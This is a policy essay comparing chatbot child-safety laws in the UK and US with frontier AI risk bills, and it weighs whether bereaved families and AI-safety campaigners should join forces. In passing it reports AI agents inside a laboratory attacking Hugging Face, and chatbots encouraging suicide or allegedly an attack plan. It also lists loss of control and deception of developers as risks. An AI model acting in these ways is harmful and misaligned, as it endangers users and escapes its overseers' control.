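Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, objected that chatbots also cause addiction and mental health problems that involve no crime. Ministers had put the power into a crime bill, so it had to concern crime. "So you end up with a partial solution," Woods told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but deepening a child's depression usually isn't. The power might not cover a chatbot that harmed a teenager in roughly the way Instagram's legal posts harmed Molly. A separate schools bill contained a power to restrict children's access to online services, which might cover some of these harms.

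The government has also not yet used the power. In December 2026 it opened a seven-week consultation on how to do so, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

The new power is most relevant to catastrophic risk where it covers terrorism, one of the priority offences. Regulations could require a chatbot company to reduce the chance that its product helps someone prepare an attack, including one with a biological weapon that could kill a great many people. But the power concerns illegal content and crimes by users. It would not require anyone to test whether a model might escape its developers' control, and a model used only in a company's own laboratory would have no British users to protect. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few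 companies that build the most powerful models, but the planned AI bill had stalled by mid-2026.

Parliament also discusses the two subjects separately. On 8 September 2026, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, made a statement on protecting children online. The next item in Hansard, the official record, was on artificial superintelligence (*Online Safety*, 2026).

Bereaved families have obtained one extension of the law that closely follows their own experience of struggling to get a dead child's data from technology companies. Under the change Hanson and Levitt describe, coroners must tell Ofcom within five working days about the death of any child aged five or over, unless the child's data is irrelevant. Ofcom can then order companies to preserve the data.

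The Act has so far expanded from social media to chatbots, and from one kind of harm to users to another. It may not yet have done much about the harm that made Molly's case famous. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Nine months is a short time, but a regulator struggling with its first task is not well placed to regulate superintelligence.

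### Two bills from the same senators

The opposing view is that a law is limited to the kind of harm that prompted it, because legislators ask whether a bill would have saved the person whose photograph is in front of them and remove provisions that seem unrelated. The mother who testified as Jane Doe in September 2025 complained that Character.AI had forced her into private arbitration. In November 2026 Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, who had both heard her, introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing arbitration when a child is harmed online. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that their subcommittee had by then moved on to Roblox, a gaming platform. It was still investigating harm to children.

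Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have also written one bill of each kind, a month apart. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), on children's chatbots, with its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), both as introduced.

| | GUARD Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 28 October 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Systems covered | Chatbots offered to people in the United States, whatever their size | AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
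| Harms named | Sexual content involving minors, suicide, self-harm, imminent violence | Loss of control, deception of developers, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, damage to civil liberties and jobs |
| Main duties | Check every user's age, keep minors away from AI companions, disclose that the chatbot is not human | Join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data and the model itself on request |
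| Penalty | Up to $100,000 per violation | At least $1 million per day |
| State laws | Keeps those that are at least as protective | Not mentioned |
| Cosponsors | 7 Democrats and 4 Republicans by December 2025 | 1 Democrat in November 2025 |
| Committee | Judiciary | Commerce |
| Progress | Approved 22–0 in April 2026, then placed on the Senate calendar | No committee vote recorded |

*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), a statement from Hawley's office, lists GUARD Act cosponsors ranging from the conservative Mike Lee to the liberal Peter Welch. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists only Blumenthal as a cosponsor of that bill. According to WTFVote's *GUARD Act*, the GUARD Act has been ready for a full Senate vote since May 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the Risk Evaluation Act after its referral to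 committee, and the bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The Risk Evaluation Act and the GUARD Act hardly overlap. The Risk Evaluation Act defines loss of control so loosely that the term could include a chatbot breaking its developer's rules in a conversation with a suicidal teenager. But the act covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, below that threshold, and companion chatbots often run on smaller models. The GUARD Act regulates chatbots that companies offer to the public, so it would not cover agents inside a laboratory, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

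One clause of the GUARD Act comes closer to addressing large-scale harm. It would punish companies that recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages suicide or imminent physical violence, whatever the user's age. It might cover the case of the father who alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack. But the clause would punish a company for what its chatbot told a user, and would not require it to test for more general dangers.

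The comparison seems to show that victims can help a bill. Bereaved parents attended the GUARD Act's launch, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). For the Risk Evaluation Act, his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) cited national security, civil liberties and labour protections but mentioned no victim.

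But the two bills differ in other ways. The Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy access to companies' most valuable secrets and ask it to draft options that include nationalisation, which few Republicans would want to endorse. The GUARD Act makes more familiar demands. *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, quotes support from established groups such as the anti-rape charity RAINN. The GUARD Act also went to a committee on which Hawley sits and Durbin is the senior Democrat, while the Risk Evaluation Act went to Commerce, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, has long wanted lighter regulation of AI. Given these differences, a children's bill with no bereaved parents behind it might still have done better than the Risk Evaluation Act.

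The Risk Evaluation Act is also weaker than its penalties suggest. It bans the release of an advanced system only if the developer refuses to take part in the testing programme. A company whose model performed alarmingly in the tests could still release it.

The two causes can compete for a committee's time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He may have had other reasons, since senators had not agreed on an AI bill. Still, this is a rare case of a chairman openly citing children's bills as the reason for delaying other AI legislation.

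### Preemption

Federal preemption could remove state laws of both kinds. In May 2025 the House voted, as part of President Trump's budget bill, to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The moratorium threatened rules on both chatbots and the most advanced models, so people worried about children and people worried about catastrophe had the same reason to oppose it.

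It is hard to tell how much the parents contributed. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups lobbied against the moratorium, but so did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht attributes the result to popular opposition channelled through Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

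Blackburn is also the parents' main Republican ally on the Kids Online Safety Act. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium that would spare child-safety laws as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. After an outcry she withdrew her support, saying the provision could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The moratorium then had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so the 99–1 result exaggerates how united the Senate had been. The parents' most visible contribution was indirect. They had spent years working with the senator whose change of mind decided the matter, and she listed children first among her reasons.

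Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. An order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also called for officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child-safety laws in place. The order made no such exception for frontier AI laws, which apply to developers of the most capable models and address large-scale dangers from those models.

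The exemption for child-safety laws protects children but could hurt everyone else who relies on state AI laws. If a federal bill would cancel both a state's chatbot law and its frontier AI law, parents who want to save the chatbot law have to oppose the whole bill, which also helps protect the frontier law. If the bill spares child-safety laws, these parents lose nothing when it passes. They may still object on principle, but they have little reason to use their few meetings with legislators on it. The remaining opponents must then persuade Congress to let states regulate to prevent a disaster that has not happened. Blackburn's short-lived agreement with Cruz suggests that a more carefully worded exemption could have saved the moratorium in 2025.

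In June 2026, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for preemption. This went beyond an exemption, because the parents would gain from a law that removed the states' frontier rules.

But preemption need not harm efforts to prevent catastrophe. In September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the bill would override state AI laws but also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. No state has this power over frontier models, so even a supporter of state regulation might accept the exchange. The negotiators had not published a text, though, and a weak federal law that cancelled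 the states' rules would be worse than none.

The phrase "duty of care" also appears in the Kids Online Safety Act, and bereaved parents have defended its inclusion for years. Their campaign may have made senators more comfortable applying it to AI. But the concept has been part of negligence law for centuries, so a lawyer drafting an AI bill could think of it without the parents.

### Frontier laws without victims

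Two states have passed frontier AI laws without a victim-advocate leading the campaign. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after negotiating changes, is similar.

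SB 53 is weak evidence of appeal to both parties, because Democrats hold three quarters of the seats in each chamber of California's legislature and did not need Republican votes. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that Garcia, a grieving mother, had supported. SB 53 had no one like her behind it, but the legislature already wanted to regulate AI and passed both bills.

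The New York votes are more interesting.

| RAISE Act, June 2025 | For–against | Democratic seats | Republican seats | Fewest Republicans who can have voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 58–1 | 41 of 63 | 22 | 17 |
| Assembly | 119–22 | 103 of 150 | 47 | 16 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat voted yes. If any did not, more Republicans must have voted yes. The Senate vote was therefore bipartisan in the strict sense, while Republicans in the Assembly were divided. Winning this Republican support did not require bereaved families to attend.

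Both laws mainly require companies to publish and report information, which is a light burden. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required developers to test their models and be able to shut them down. As with drunk driving, the burden of the remedy seems to have mattered a great deal. A disclosure law in a Democratic state may not need identifiable victims to pass, but they may help pass a law that would stop a company from selling its best product.

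In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, tried a different combination with a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for both public safety and protecting children. The White House told Utah's senators that it categorically opposed the bill. The administration says it supports child-safety laws, but including children did not make the frontier rules acceptable to it.

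In Congress, the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more to advance frontier AI bills than any victim's family had. By early December 2026, several such bills were before Congress besides the one Cruz was negotiating. None had become law, and the main ones would leave stronger state laws in force.

### Whether anyone could steer a broader movement

Advocates disagree about whether to seek allies among people with other complaints about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that they must. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office where at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, carried signs that few passers-by would have understood. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination",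 meaning children, jobs and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said there was reason to start with the people AI has already hurt, because they will fight the hardest, and MADD's history supports that prediction.

Leicht had argued against such a movement in September 2025. He expects people to join because they dislike technology companies, fear for their jobs or worry about the environment, and he thinks the leaders would soon have to follow them. He told Transformer that popular causes such as child-safety legislation don't necessarily make good policy on catastrophic risk.

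Leicht's most original argument is that a movement against extinction risk cannot easily show its members why last year's demand is out of date, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. Campaigners for road safety could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. MADD likewise moved from sentencing to the drinking age to devices in cars. Leicht's example of an outdated demand is a limit on training computation, which would have become unworkable as the technology changed. The Risk Evaluation Act has this weakness, because it fixes its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed a resolution approving the new one.

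Leicht also fears that a movement built with AI-safety donors' money would discredit the public support that already exists. He thinks the moratorium failed because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If professional organisers had been behind the opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls as a paid campaign.

These are good warnings, but Leicht's alternative is closer to Transformer's than it first appears. He recommends narrow groups that honestly represent one constituency, such as young people, artists or workers, and praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. A group of bereaved parents would fit his description well. He objects to absorbing such groups into a single movement aimed at preventing extinction.

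McCoy answers that Congress will write AI laws anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. That is also true, and experts alone seem unlikely to win a strong law against the companies' opposition. But if catastrophic risk is one demand among twenty, legislators can grant the other nineteen and say they have responded. Engagious's focus groups suggest a way to limit this problem, since participants supported testing and incident reports whether or not they feared catastrophe. A coalition could agree on those measures in advance and refuse to endorse any bill that lacked them. All its members would have to keep to that agreement, including the parents, who might then have to withhold support from a bill that would protect children.

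### What campaigners owe the families

Critics already accuse sponsors of children's bills of hiding another purpose. Virtual Uncle, a small blog, claims that for the GUARD Act's sponsors "companion bots are the moral hook" and identity checks are the real aim. The bill would require everyone who uses a chatbot to open an account, and it would freeze existing accounts until their holders prove their age. But Hawley has campaigned openly for age checks since 2023. The blog identifies a real drawback of the bill without giving evidence of a hidden motive.

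The accusation would be fairer against a campaigner who publicized a teenager's death while privately caring only about superintelligence. The industry's supporters are looking for such cases. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch how AI-safety donors fund policy work. In 2025, OpenAI sent Encode a legal demand for documents about Encode's funding and its work on SB 53.

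Some organisations openly work on both causes. Encode co-sponsored SB 53. In January 2025 it also joined the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent Garcia and the Raines, in a complaint to federal regulators about the companion chatbot Replika. The Center for Humane Technology has advised the legal teams in both families' cases, and its founders have warned about AI and human extinction since 2023. These connections are not evidence that anyone is manipulating the families, because a person can sincerely believe that the same companies are careless with children and with everyone else.

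The Raines' lawsuit gives that belief some support. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release it before a Google announcement. If that is true, the competition that Coxon says will lead companies to build uncontrollable systems had already contributed to a boy's death. This is the most honest way to cite a victim in an argument about catastrophic risk, because it relies on the company's alleged conduct and not only on sympathy. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death, and no court has evaluated the allegation about safety testing.

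The parents' requests to Congress have concerned the products children use, access to evidence and the right to sue. In September 2025, Matthew Raine testified that on the day his son Adam died, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in a talk that companies should release AI and learn from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "Low stakes for who?" With that question he disputed the idea that only future systems are dangerous, but he did not endorse rules on superintelligence.

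People can easily miss that distinction. When KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, reported on the GUARD Act's launch, it described Garcia's and the Raines' stories and then called the senators' bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. This was evidently a mistake, since the report went on to describe the GUARD Act's age checks, but a reader would have come away thinking that the parents had gone to Washington to support a bill about loss of control. A campaigner who deliberately gave that impression would be misusing the families' authority, even if the bill was a good one.

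A family that lets campaigners tell its child's story in support of one law has not agreed to its use for another. Rob Tibbetts asked politicians to stop using his daughter's death for a cause she opposed. Campaigners should therefore ask the family to endorse the new bill specifically, explain how it differs from the one the family already supports, and accept a refusal.

The family's interests may also conflict with the campaign's. A settlement can spare parents a trial in which the company's lawyers would examine their child's mental health and their own behaviour at home, but campaigners might prefer a trial for the evidence and publicity it would produce. Linking a child's death to human extinction could harm the lawsuit by letting the company portray the parents as activists. The family's lawyer, who owes loyalty only to the family, should be the one to advise them on that.
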